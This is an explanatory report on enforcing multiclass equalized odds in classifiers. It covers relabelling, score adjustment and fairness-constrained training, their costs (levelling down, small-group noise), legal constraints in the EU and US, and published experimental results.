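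Grazioso and colleagues explain that the Act leaves the choice of fairness metric to providers, to technical standards and ultimately to the interpretation of EU discrimination law. Providers therefore have no explicit duty to compare whole confusion matrices. Discrimination law may still make the comparison worthwhile before a system goes into use, because its definition of indirect discrimination includes practices that would cause a disadvantage, even if they haven't yet.

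Data protection law affects which groups a provider can check. It gives special protection to data on racial or ethnic origin and on health, but not to data on sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards, but it didn't give outside auditors access to that data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to company data, but Zaccour and colleagues point out that such rules mostly cover large online platforms, not the algorithms that public services use to make decisions about people.

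## Enforcing the criterion by relabelling a finished classifier's outputs

Suppose a hospital has bought a diagnostic tool, finds that its confusion matrices differ between groups, and can't retrain it. The hospital can still change the tool's outputs before anyone acts on them, which is called *post-processing*. The simplest version uses only the predicted label and the patient's group, and randomly keeps or replaces the label with probabilities fixed in advance for each group. Hardt and colleagues worked out this method for two labels in 2016, and Putzel and Lee extended it to any number of labels in 2022.

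### How relabelling changes a confusion matrix

With two labels and two groups, the hospital chooses four probabilities. For each group, it sets the chance that a patient ends up flagged if the tool flagged them, and the chance if the tool didn't. The simplest rules are to flag everybody, flag nobody, keep every prediction or reverse every prediction. Each rule gives the group a false positive rate and a true positive rate, which can be plotted as a point on a graph. By choosing among the four rules at random, the hospital can reach any point in the parallelogram with those four corners. Both groups can have the same pair of rates only where their parallelograms overlap, and Hardt and colleagues pick the point in the overlap with the lowest expected loss.

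With more labels, let R_a(z, z′) be the probability of changing predicted label z into label z′ for someone in group a, and let M_a be the group's original confusion matrix. A person with true label y can arrive at z′ from any of the original predictions, so

new rate of z′ given y = Σ M_a(y, z) × R_a(z, z′), summed over all predicted labels z.

This is the matrix product M_a R_a. The formula assumes that, among people with the same group and the same original prediction, the new label does not depend on the true label. This holds whenever a computer draws the new label using only the old label and the group. Putzel and Lee seem mistaken in thinking that the assumption fails when the original predictions are weak, for example completely random. Weak predictions make the relabelled classifier useless, but the formula is still correct.

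The hospital can estimate M_a from past records, so the only unknowns are the relabelling probabilities. Each new cell is a weighted sum of these unknowns, which makes the requirement that all groups share one matrix a set of linear equations. The expected loss is also linear:

expected loss = Σ P(A = a, Y = y) × (new rate of z′ given y in group a) × (loss from predicting z′ when the truth is y),

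summed over all groups, true labels and new labels. A linear program can therefore find the relabelling with the lowest loss among all those that satisfy multiclass equalized odds. There is always at least one, because the hospital can give everybody the same label.

Putzel and Lee try two kinds of loss. The *unweighted* loss counts every mistake equally, so minimizing it maximizes overall accuracy. The *weighted* loss divides each mistake by the share of people with the same group and true label, so minimizing it maximizes the average recall and gives small groups as much influence as large ones.

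For k labels and m groups, there are k × k × m relabelling probabilities.

| | 3 labels, 2 groups | 5 labels, 51 jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling probabilities | 18 | 1,275 |
| Equations making each set of probabilities sum to one | 6 | 255 |
| Equations making the groups' matrices equal | 6 | 1,000 |
| Choices left | 6 | 20 |

Solving the program amounts to choosing the one confusion matrix that all groups will share, so there are as many free choices as there are free cells in that matrix. Standard software can solve the larger program quickly. Hardt and colleagues point out that the method needs only aggregate data, so a company could use it without giving anybody access to individual records.

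### What equality costs

Suppose three labels are equally common in two groups. The tool recognizes 90% of the people with each label in group one and 70% in group two, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels. Relabelling can't raise group two's average recall, because each predicted label is already the best guess that one can make from the prediction alone. Group one therefore has to come down. If the hospital replaces a share λ of group one's predictions with labels drawn uniformly at random, recall becomes

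0.9 × (1 − λ) + λ/3,

which equals 0.7 when λ is about 35%. A third of the random labels happen to match the old ones, so about 24% of the predictions actually change. Out of 300 people in group one, the tool now classifies 210 correctly instead of 270. In group two it classifies 210 out of 300 correctly, as before.

The hospital has to draw the new labels at random. In group one, each prediction has about a 76% chance of keeping its label and about a 12% chance of changing to each of the other two. If the software always chose the most probable new label, it would keep every original prediction, and the 20-point gap would remain.

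Because the relabelling is random, two patients from the same group with identical records can get different diagnoses. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) object to similar randomisation in lending, where the chance of approval depends on which range an applicant's credit score falls in. In their example, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance. Relabelling from the prediction alone ignores the score entirely, so a patient with a textbook heart attack is as likely to lose the correct label as a borderline case.

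Relabelling can also make both groups worse off. With the original diagnostic tool and the same group sizes as before, the linear program gives the following result for heart attack patients under either kind of loss.

| | Predicted heart attack | Predicted stroke | Predicted anxiety attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, before | 80% | 4% | 16% |
| Men, before | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Both, after | 68% | 16% | 16% |

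The program changes about 15% of women's "heart attack" labels to "stroke" and about 15% of men's to "anxiety attack", and makes small further changes to keep the other rows equal. Women with heart attacks are as likely as before to be misdiagnosed with anxiety, while men with heart attacks are four times as likely as before. Overall accuracy falls from 87.5% to 85.1% in both groups.

Correcting the women's errors directly would introduce more new errors. Of every 1,000 women, the tool labels 667 as having anxiety attacks, and only 32 of them have heart attacks. The program can't distinguish these 32 from the rest, so correcting the label for half of them would also mean relabelling about 315 of the 630 women who really have anxiety attacks.

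### One group at chance level

If a classifier's predictions for one group are unrelated to the true labels, every row of that group's confusion matrix is the same. Relabelling multiplies each row by the same matrix of probabilities, so the rows stay identical. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same confusion matrix, so the rows must be identical in every other group too. A classifier that worked well in 50 jurisdictions but at chance level in one would have to be reduced to chance level in all 51.

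The same argument applies to two labels at a time. If the tool can't distinguish level I from level II patients in one state, relabelling must remove that distinction everywhere. More generally, relabelling can't increase the difference between two rows of a matrix, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between their cells. In the three-label example, any two rows differ by 0.85 in group one and 0.55 in group two, so in the shared matrix they can differ by at most 0.55. For each of the ten pairs of levels on a five-level triage scale, the state where the tool separates the two levels worst sets the limit for the whole country, and that state may differ from pair to pair.

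Chance errors in small samples make this worse. Suppose the test records contain three level I and three level II patients from Wyoming, and the tool happens to label all six as level II. The two estimated rows of Wyoming's confusion matrix would be identical, so the linear program would stop the tool from distinguishing these levels anywhere in the United States, even if it actually distinguishes them well in Wyoming.

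### Putzel and Lee's experiments

Putzel and Lee tested the method on four data sets with two groups each, using the weighted loss and requiring every cell to match. They first fitted and tested the relabelling on the same people. They then used cross-validation, fitting the relabelling on 80% of the people, applying it to the other 20%, and repeating this until everyone had been held out once. Disparity here is the average gap over the cells of the confusion matrices.

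| Data | People | Labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, same people | Accuracy after, held-out people | Disparity before | Disparity after, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 22,406 | 3 | 88% | 88% | 83% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Parkinson's severity | 5,875 | 3 | 93% | 91% | 82% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 3 | 74% | 71% | 61% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Obesity | 1,490 | 5 | 78% | 73% | 41% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

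The disparity fell to exactly zero in all four data sets among the people used for fitting, but it rose in three of them among held-out people, and the obesity classifier became practically unusable. Putzel and Lee conclude that the method needs many records relative to the number of labels and groups.

On the bar exam data, the adjustment made the confusion matrices nearly equal, but the adjusted classifier could hardly tell the outcomes apart. Its average recall was 36% before the adjustment and 33% afterwards on held-out people. With three labels, predictions independent of the true label also have an average recall of 33%. The classifier's accuracy was still high, presumably because most people pass on the first attempt.

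Sample size probably doesn't explain all of the losses either. In the Parkinson's data, each fit used about 4,700 people, or nearly 800 per row of each confusion matrix on average. With that many people, an estimated recall of around 93% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, yet accuracy was 9 points lower on held-out people than on the people used for fitting. The published results don't show what else caused the drop.

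In their simulations, 30% of the solutions under the unweighted loss stopped predicting at least one label, compared with 0.2% under the weighted loss. Dropping a rare label makes the matrices easier to equalize, with little loss of accuracy. If 2% of patients belong at the most urgent triage level, a tool that never assigns that level loses at most 2 percentage points of accuracy, and its recall for that level is zero in every group. A hospital that used the unweighted loss would have to check that the tool still predicts every label before trusting a high accuracy figure.

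The simulations also fit the argument about chance-level groups. With three groups, the loss in accuracy relative to the original classifier was 15 to 18 percentage points larger when the smaller groups' recall was near chance than when the original bias was mild. Losses were generally larger with three groups than with two, and Putzel and Lee expect them to keep growing as groups are added.

No direct replication of these experiments appears to exist. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) adjusts a classifier with many labels but equalizes only the recalls, to save computation. Other methods, such as the one in Xian and Zhao's *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), use more information than the predicted label. There is more encouraging evidence for post-processing in general. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) covers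 more than 11,000 trained models and finds that adjusting the most accurate one can achieve any of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates. Even the best available trade-off can still greatly reduce accuracy.

### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to fairness achieved by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone else, which they call *levelling down*. They imagine a tool that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can reduce the gap by moving the least certain Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. If a gap remains once further changes would cause too many false alarms, the developer can close it only by moving some white patients from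 "high risk" to "low risk", which leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and helps no Black patient.

They blame the way developers select models. A parity criterion requires the groups' rates to match but doesn't set how high they should be. A developer who then maximizes accuracy will change the predictions that can be changed with the least loss of accuracy, including uncertain cases in the better-served group.

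Some fairness criteria can be met without levelling down. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) studies the best possible yes/no classifier that limits the gap between groups in a single rate, such as the true positive rate. It proves that if the classifier can use each person's group, it never lowers that rate for the worse-off group. A lender, for example, can always raise a group's true positive rate by approving more applicants from that group. This also raises the group's false positive rate, which equalized odds constrains but a single-rate criterion may not. In the three-label example, group two cannot gain under equalized odds.

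Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods, including post-processing for equalized odds, on 44 prediction tasks with two labels. Depending on the method, the true positive rate of the disadvantaged groups rose substantially in 22% to 88% of tasks, while that of the advantaged groups fell substantially in 25% to 63%. A higher true positive rate isn't a pure gain if the classifier is simply giving the favorable label to more people.

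Levelling down can also happen in deployed systems. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a system that Meta built to comply with a legal settlement. The system reduced the disparities measured under the settlement but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's measures differ from equalized odds, but a system can also satisfy them by making every group worse off.

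Hardt and colleagues see such losses as an incentive to improve the model. The incentive is especially strong under equalized odds, because the loss from predicting poorly for a small group isn't proportional to the group's size.

How well this works depends on who bears the losses. In the credit simulation, most of the cost fell on the lender, but Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that creditworthy applicants from all groups also found it slightly harder to get loans. In the three-label example, the harm falls on the 60 additional people who are wrongly diagnosed, and the hospital may not notice. Hardt and colleagues also recommend post-processing only when investing in better data and features is no longer possible. But if the hospital can't improve the tool, an incentive to improve it achieves nothing, and the hospital would often do better to stop using the tool for the group it serves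 badly.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If the minimum recall were 70%, the hospital could leave both groups' predictions unchanged. If it were 75%, relabelling couldn't help, and the hospital would need a better tool for group two. A less drastic change is to tolerate a small gap. Allowing 10 points between the groups' recalls would reduce the share of group one's predictions replaced at random from 35% to about 18%. But a small gap may bring only a proportionately small improvement, since performance in three of Putzel and Lee's four data sets improved roughly in proportion to the gap they allowed.

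### Is it legal to relabel by group?

The method gives people with the same prediction different chances of each final label because of their group. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011), employers may not change a job applicant's test score or result, or set a different passing mark, because of that person's race, sex, religion, color or national origin. A National Academies committee had earlier recommended that a government job-referral system continue some adjustment of test scores by group. Lawyers could dispute whether a particular screening tool is a test, but relabelling its results by race closely resembles what the statute forbids. Yang and colleagues note that lenders face a similar rule, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't let them use an applicant's race or gender explicitly when deciding on a loan.

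Constitutional law leads to the same conclusion for race. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that the Supreme Court now treats racial classifications as equally suspect whether they are meant to reduce inequality or to preserve it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates outscored Black candidates, and the Court held that this was itself racial discrimination under employment law. Banks and colleagues fear that courts could apply similar reasoning to an employer that merely retrains a model to narrow a racial gap. They see support for this in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting rights decision from April 2026, and in a Justice Department opinion from June 2026, which doesn't bind the courts.

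Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) takes a narrower view of what the law forbids. It argues that being aware of race isn't discrimination in itself, so a decision maker may revise a process or remove an unnecessary barrier because it harms a disadvantaged group. But this defense covers only changes that don't decide individual cases by preferring one group over another. Relabelling by race does decide cases that way, so it is much harder to defend than retraining.

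Hospitals may have more freedom to use sex, because some diseases differ between women and men. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason the law may permit clinical models to use such attributes. It would hardly justify changing 15% of men's "heart attack" labels to "anxiety attack", because that change doesn't reflect any medical difference. The Supreme Court applied the constitutional standard to private universities because they received federal money, so a hospital that receives it would probably face much the same objections to using race as a public body would.

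Banks and colleagues quote Justice Gorsuch's summary of the standards: strict scrutiny for race and national origin, intermediate scrutiny for sex, and lenient "rational-basis" review for more ordinary distinctions. State of residence would usually fall into the last category, although other constitutional rules limit how a state may treat people from elsewhere. Private companies must also follow the rules of their own industry, such as state insurance law.

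A hospital could try to avoid the legal problem by using the same relabelling probabilities for everyone. In the three-label example, the two groups' matrices would then match only if the new labels ignored the old ones, which would make predictions for both groups no better than chance. The original diagnostic tool could keep some of its value only by treating "stroke" and "anxiety attack" predictions as interchangeable.

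## Enforcing the criterion through scores or during training

Relabelling from the prediction alone introduces unnecessary errors because it treats all patients with the same label alike. The original diagnostic tool labels 32 women's heart attacks as anxiety attacks, and correcting 16 of them this way would introduce about 315 new errors. But most classifiers also produce *scores*, the estimated probability of each label. Suppose the scores are accurate, and 40 of the women labelled as having anxiety attacks have a score of 40% for a heart attack. Relabelling only those 40 would correct 16 heart attacks and introduce at most 24 new errors.

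With scores, the hospital can also choose which patients to relabel, so it seldom needs to draw labels at random. It needs to know patients' groups only when it fits the adjustment, not when it makes decisions. A developer who retrains the model can get the same advantages.

### The optimal rule

Zhang and colleagues derive the most accurate classifier that keeps every rate in each group's confusion matrix within a tolerance ξ of the corresponding rate for the whole population.

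1. Every cell of every group's matrix has a price. The price is positive only if the group's rate is at the upper limit of the tolerance and negative only if it is at the lower limit. If the rate is strictly within the tolerance, the price is zero.
2. For each patient, a model estimates the probability of every combination of true label and group from the patient's record x.
3. The prices turn the probability of each label into an adjusted score.
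4. The label with the highest adjusted score wins.

For equalized odds, their general formula works out as

adjusted score for z = P(Y = z | x) − Σ price(y, z, a) × [P(A = a, Y = y | x) / P(A = a, Y = y) − P(Y = y | x) / P(Y = y)],

summed over all true labels y and groups a. The bracket is positive if the patient looks more like the people in group a with true label y than like people with that true label in general. Giving such a patient the label z would push the group's rate in that cell above the population's rate.

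For example, suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and 20% of each have heart attacks. The classifier labels too many of the women's heart attacks "anxiety attack", so that cell of the women's confusion matrix has a penalty of 0.1, and all other penalties are zero. Three patients each have a 40% chance of a heart attack, 10% of a stroke and 50% of an anxiety attack. Their records don't state their sex but give some indication of it.

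| | First patient | Second patient | Third patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being a woman, if this is a heart attack | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of being a woman with a heart attack | 36% | 20% | 4% |
| Bracket | 0.36/0.10 − 0.40/0.20 = 1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Adjusted score for anxiety attack | 0.50 − 0.16 = 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Adjusted score for heart attack | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Label** | **heart attack** | **anxiety attack** | **anxiety attack** |

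The first patient's label changes because a woman with a heart attack would probably have a record like this one. If the patient is actually a man, he gets the new label too.

The example also shows what critics of equalized odds dislike. All three patients are equally likely to be having a heart attack, but the rule gives that label only to the one whose record looks female. Leaving sex or race out of the record does not remove every legal concern, because the rule still acts on a guess about the patient's group, and a court might treat a guess about race much like a recorded answer.

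If the record gives no information about the group beyond what the true label gives, any classifier that uses only the record satisfies equalized odds. Every bracket is then zero, so the multipliers have no effect and no correction is needed.

Random choice matters only when two labels tie for the highest adjusted score. Ties are rare if scores vary smoothly, but common if the classifier produces only a few distinct scores. In the extreme case, the classifier outputs only labels, so everybody in a group with the same prediction has the same tie between labels, and the hospital must again relabel at random.

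#### What a price measures

The *accuracy-fairness frontier* shows, for each tolerance, the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach with the same information. The Lagrange multipliers on the fairness constraints give its slope. If there is only one multiplier and it equals 0.1, loosening the tolerance by one percentage point raises the best possible accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

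The theorem implies that the frontier can get steeper but never flatter as the tolerance tightens. Closing the first few points of a gap therefore usually reduces performance only a little, but closing the last few may reduce it a lot. If a hospital insists on exact equality, most of its lost performance could come from the last small improvement.

Zhang and colleagues found that enforcing equalized odds sometimes raised accuracy on the Adult census data. The original model must have been below the frontier, because a constraint can't improve the accuracy of a classifier that is already as accurate as possible.

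### Learning the prices

The penalties for violating the constraints depend on the true probabilities, which nobody knows, so software has to find the penalties from data. Agarwal and colleagues' *reductions* approach of 2018 does this for two labels by repeatedly training an ordinary classifier. After each round, the software measures the gaps, raises the penalty on the most violated constraint, and reweights the training examples so that the next classifier avoids those errors. The result is a random mixture of all the classifiers, so two identical patients can get different labels.

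*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends this method to any number of labels and constrains every cell of the confusion matrix. In each round, every training example gets a weight for each label, based on its recorded label and the current penalties for violating the constraints. The software temporarily gives each example the label with the highest weight and trains the next classifier on these labels.

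Zhang and colleagues' training method changes the penalty for each error and leaves the labels as they are. Each group has a table of penalties, with a row for each true label, calculated from the Lagrange multipliers on the fairness constraints. The method alternates between training the model for a while with these penalties and updating the multipliers. To avoid a random mixture of models, the developer can average the multipliers over all rounds and train one last model with the averages.

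The two methods update their Lagrange multipliers differently, which could matter when the protected attribute has many values. With five labels, going from two groups to 51 increases the number of multipliers in Zhang and colleagues' method from 50 to 1,275. Their bound then requires about 25 times as many rounds to guarantee the same optimization error. The bound for Boubekraoui and colleagues' method grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so it requires about 1.7 times as many. These are worst-case figures, and neither paper tests close to 51 groups.

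#### Adjusting a finished model

Zhang and colleagues' other method doesn't change the original model. It uses a second model to estimate a person's group from their record and true label, then finds the weights on the fairness constraints by minimizing a *convex* function. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so this search can't get stuck at a poor solution, unlike the search for DCP's baseline.

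To make this function smooth, they replace the winner-takes-all step with a random choice that strongly favors high scores. Each label's probability is proportional to exp(adjusted score / τ), so a smaller τ brings the choice closer to always picking the winner. They tried τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.02 and describe the result as nearly deterministic, which is true for clear cases but not for close ones. The first patient in the example would get the label "heart attack" about 77% of the time with τ = 0.05 and 95% with τ = 0.02.

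The hospital can avoid this by always choosing the highest score, at the risk of a slightly larger gap. Zhang and colleagues compared random and fixed choices on four data sets, though under demographic parity rather than equalized odds. Switching between the two changed accuracy by less than one percentage point and the gap by about one point at most.

### Error bounds and small groups

Both methods can satisfy the tolerance in the training data and exceed it among new people. For the training method, Zhang and colleagues bound the excess by the optimization error plus a sum over all groups, roughly

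constant × Σ √(complexity of the model / Nₐ),

where Nₐ is the number of training records from group a. The constant grows when a true label is rare within some group. Because each group's own sample size appears, one small group can dominate the sum. In the sample of 10,000 with 17 people from Wyoming, that state adds nearly eight times as much as a state with 1,000 people.

The bound gives no useful guarantee for 51 jurisdictions. At 95% confidence and with five labels, Wyoming's share of one term exceeds 1 even before multiplying by the constant, and no gap can be larger than 1. If all 51 groups were equally large and a fifth of each group had each label, getting that one term below 5 percentage points would take more than two billion records per group. The bound still implies that the method approaches the optimum as the data grow, and actual gaps are usually far smaller than such worst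 cases.

The bound for adjusting a finished model depends on the total sample and the smallest group's share of it. If Wyoming has 0.17% of the records, the guarantee applies only from about 80,000 records. The bound also adds up the errors of the models that estimate labels and groups. This is a practical weakness because the method calculates its gaps from these estimates. If the label model is overconfident about patients from one state, the method can appear to have closed the gaps when it has not.

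### Results with up to eight groups

Zhang and colleagues tested their methods on four sources of data. The Adult task has two labels and uses gender as the protected attribute. The other tasks have four or five labels:

- about 1.4 million Brazilian students, with exam scores in five bands and race as the protected attribute
- about 1.7 million US census records, with five income bands and five racial groups
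- about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with four labels (smiling or not, big nose or not) and age as the protected attribute.

To test larger numbers of groups and labels, they combined more of the photographs' attributes. They defined the protected groups by whether the person is young, male and black-haired, and the labels by whether the person is smiling, is attractive, has a big nose and has bags under the eyes. The tolerance was 5 percentage points. The gap in the table is the largest difference between a group's rate and the population's in any cell of the confusion matrix.

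| Groups | Labels | Independent equalities | Ordinary training: accuracy, gap | Fair training: accuracy, gap | Adjusted scores: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 75.8%, 15 points | 75.2%, 6 points | 75.2%, 6 points |
| 4 | 8 | 168 | 63.5%, 44 points | 58.5%, 9 points | 60.9%, 8 points |
| 8 | 16 | 1,680 | 56.3%, 71 points | 48.9%, 35 points | 46.4%, 26 points |

Both methods reduce the gap at every task size. With two groups, they nearly meet the tolerance and lose almost no accuracy. With eight groups and 16 labels, they lose 7 to 10 percentage points of accuracy, and the remaining gap is still five to seven times the tolerance. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because a few combinations, such as attractive older men with bags under their eyes, could be rare in the test photographs.

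The largest task is the most relevant evidence for attributes with many values, since it involves more equalities than a task with five labels and 51 groups would. But most of those equalities come from its 16 labels, not from its groups. It also doesn't test how the methods would handle 51 jurisdictions, the largest of which would have dozens of times as many records as the smallest.

Boubekraoui and colleagues used seven data sets, each with two groups and more than two labels. They trained on 90% of the records, tested on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times. The table compares ordinary logistic regression with the version of their method that enforces equalized odds.

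| Data (protected attribute) | Records | Labels | Recall gap before | Recall gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice (religion) | 1,473 | 3 | 22 points | 15 points | 61% | 61% |
| Crime in US communities (race) | 1,994 | 5 | 52 points | 39 points | 47% | 45% |
| Drug use (race) | 1,885 | 3 | 36 points | 32 points | 69% | 69% |
| Law school admission (gender) | 20,427 | 3 | 11 points | 8 points | 67% | 69% |
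| Obesity (age) | 1,490 | 5 | 57 points | 37 points | 67% | 65% |
| Parkinson's severity (age) | 5,875 | 3 | 35 points | 16 points | 47% | 48% |
| Wine quality (type of wine) | 6,438 | 4 | 16 points | 6 points | 45% | 46% |

The recall gap fell in every data set, and accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. But gaps of more than 30 points remained in three data sets. Chance probably explains part of these gaps. Each test set for obesity has 149 people, or about 15 per row of each confusion matrix. With so few people, even a classifier whose true recalls were all 65% would show a largest recall gap of around 20 points or more on average.

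A bigger problem is that the method constrains every cell, but Boubekraoui and colleagues never measured every cell afterwards. Besides recalls, they measured the average difference in true and false positive rates, taking one label at a time. This measure is zero for the tool described earlier, even though that tool mislabels heart attacks as anxiety four times as often in women as in men. The results are good evidence that the method narrows recall gaps, but they don't show whether groups end up with similar kinds of errors.

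Boubekraoui and colleagues also ran Putzel and Lee's label-only method. On the drug-use data, it had a recall gap of 57 points and an accuracy of 46%, both much worse than with no correction. Retraining took about 10 seconds per model, compared with 2 for ordinary logistic regression, but this difference would rarely be a reason to avoid retraining.

### Other ways to use scores or training

Two earlier methods also adjust the scores of a finished model. *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* uses *information projection*, which looks for the fair classifier whose probabilities are closest to the original ones. The resulting classifier multiplies each label's score by a factor that depends on the patient's record, then rescales the scores to sum to one. For example, if the factor for "anxiety attack" is 0.6 and the others are 1, scores of 40%, 10% and 50% become 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%. This method minimizes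 the change in scores rather than the number of errors, so it may not reach the frontier.

The main advantage of the method in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* is speed. On 1.4 million student records with two labels, it took about 11 minutes, compared with 224 minutes for the reductions approach, which has to retrain the model many times. The main experiment with five labels merged five racial categories into two, White and Asian students versus everyone else, and measured a one-versus-rest version of equalized odds. A supplementary experiment used five groups. The paper warns that performance may degrade as the number of groups and labels grows.

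Xian and Zhao's 2024 method is closer to Zhang and colleagues' rule. It formulates the problem as a linear program over the scores and derives its adjustments from the program's dual variables. According to Zhang and colleagues, its theory assumes that scores vary continuously, which can fail for models with few distinct scores, such as small decision trees. Their own theorem does not need this assumption.

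*Adversarial training* uses a second model instead of explicit penalties on differences between groups. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* trains the classifier alongside this second model, the adversary, which is trained to predict each person's group from the classifier's prediction and the true label. Training penalizes the classifier whenever the adversary succeeds. If even the best possible adversary does no better than it could from the true label alone, the prediction adds no information about the group beyond what the true label provides, which is exactly equalized odds. A weak adversary, however, may miss a real difference. On the five-label student data, *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* found that adversarial training reduced accuracy only slightly but narrowed the gap less than information projection did.

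Dentcheva and Tian calculate a misclassification risk for each group and train the classifier, without constraints, to minimize an overall risk that gives extra weight to the groups with the highest risks. In one version, the overall risk is the average over groups plus a penalty for groups above the average. Suppose two equally large groups have risks of 10% and 30%, and the penalty has its full weight. The average is 20%, and half the population is 10 points above it, so the overall risk is 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 25%.

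If the developer made the first group as badly off as the second, the overall risk would rise to 30%. With *coherent* risk measures, the kind that Dentcheva and Tian use, making one group worse off without helping another can never improve the result, so the method doesn't reward levelling down. However, it doesn't guarantee equalized odds. Two groups can have the same misclassification risk but very different kinds of errors, and a group with few people adds little to an average weighted by size.

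### Does fairness in the training data last?

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* examines why a classifier can be fair to the people in its training data but unfair to others. It notes that methods that change training often have no guarantee against this. Its bounds don't establish whether multiclass equalized odds achieved on the training data will hold for other people.

A correction can create unfairness. Suppose a classifier puts 20% of level III patients in level IV in each of two states, and the training data include 39 level III patients from each state. The measured rates will typically differ by about 9 percentage points by chance. A method that forces them to match will then push the real rates about 9 points apart. This probably helps explain why Putzel and Lee's adjustment increased disparities among held-out people.

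Using scores should reduce the problem, because a few hundred patients' probabilities contain more information than their labels. Allowing some gap between groups also helps, since the method then corrects fewer small differences that arose by chance. But neither helps much if a group has only a handful of records, and a method with a separate penalty for every cell in every group has many ways to fit noise.

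The published tests on new data cover few groups.

| Work | Most groups in an experiment with more than two labels | What it measured for equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | every cell |
| *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* | 2 in the main experiment, 5 in a supplementary one | recalls and one-versus-rest false positive rates |
| Boubekraoui and colleagues | 2 | recalls and one-versus-rest false positive rates |

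A developer who wanted to enforce equalized odds across states would therefore have to test the result on records held out from training, and small states have few to hold out. Zhang and colleagues held out 40% of their data. The same split would leave about ten of Wyoming's 17 patients for training and seven for testing. Seven patients spread over five triage levels are too few to tell whether the correction helped or harmed Wyoming's patients.
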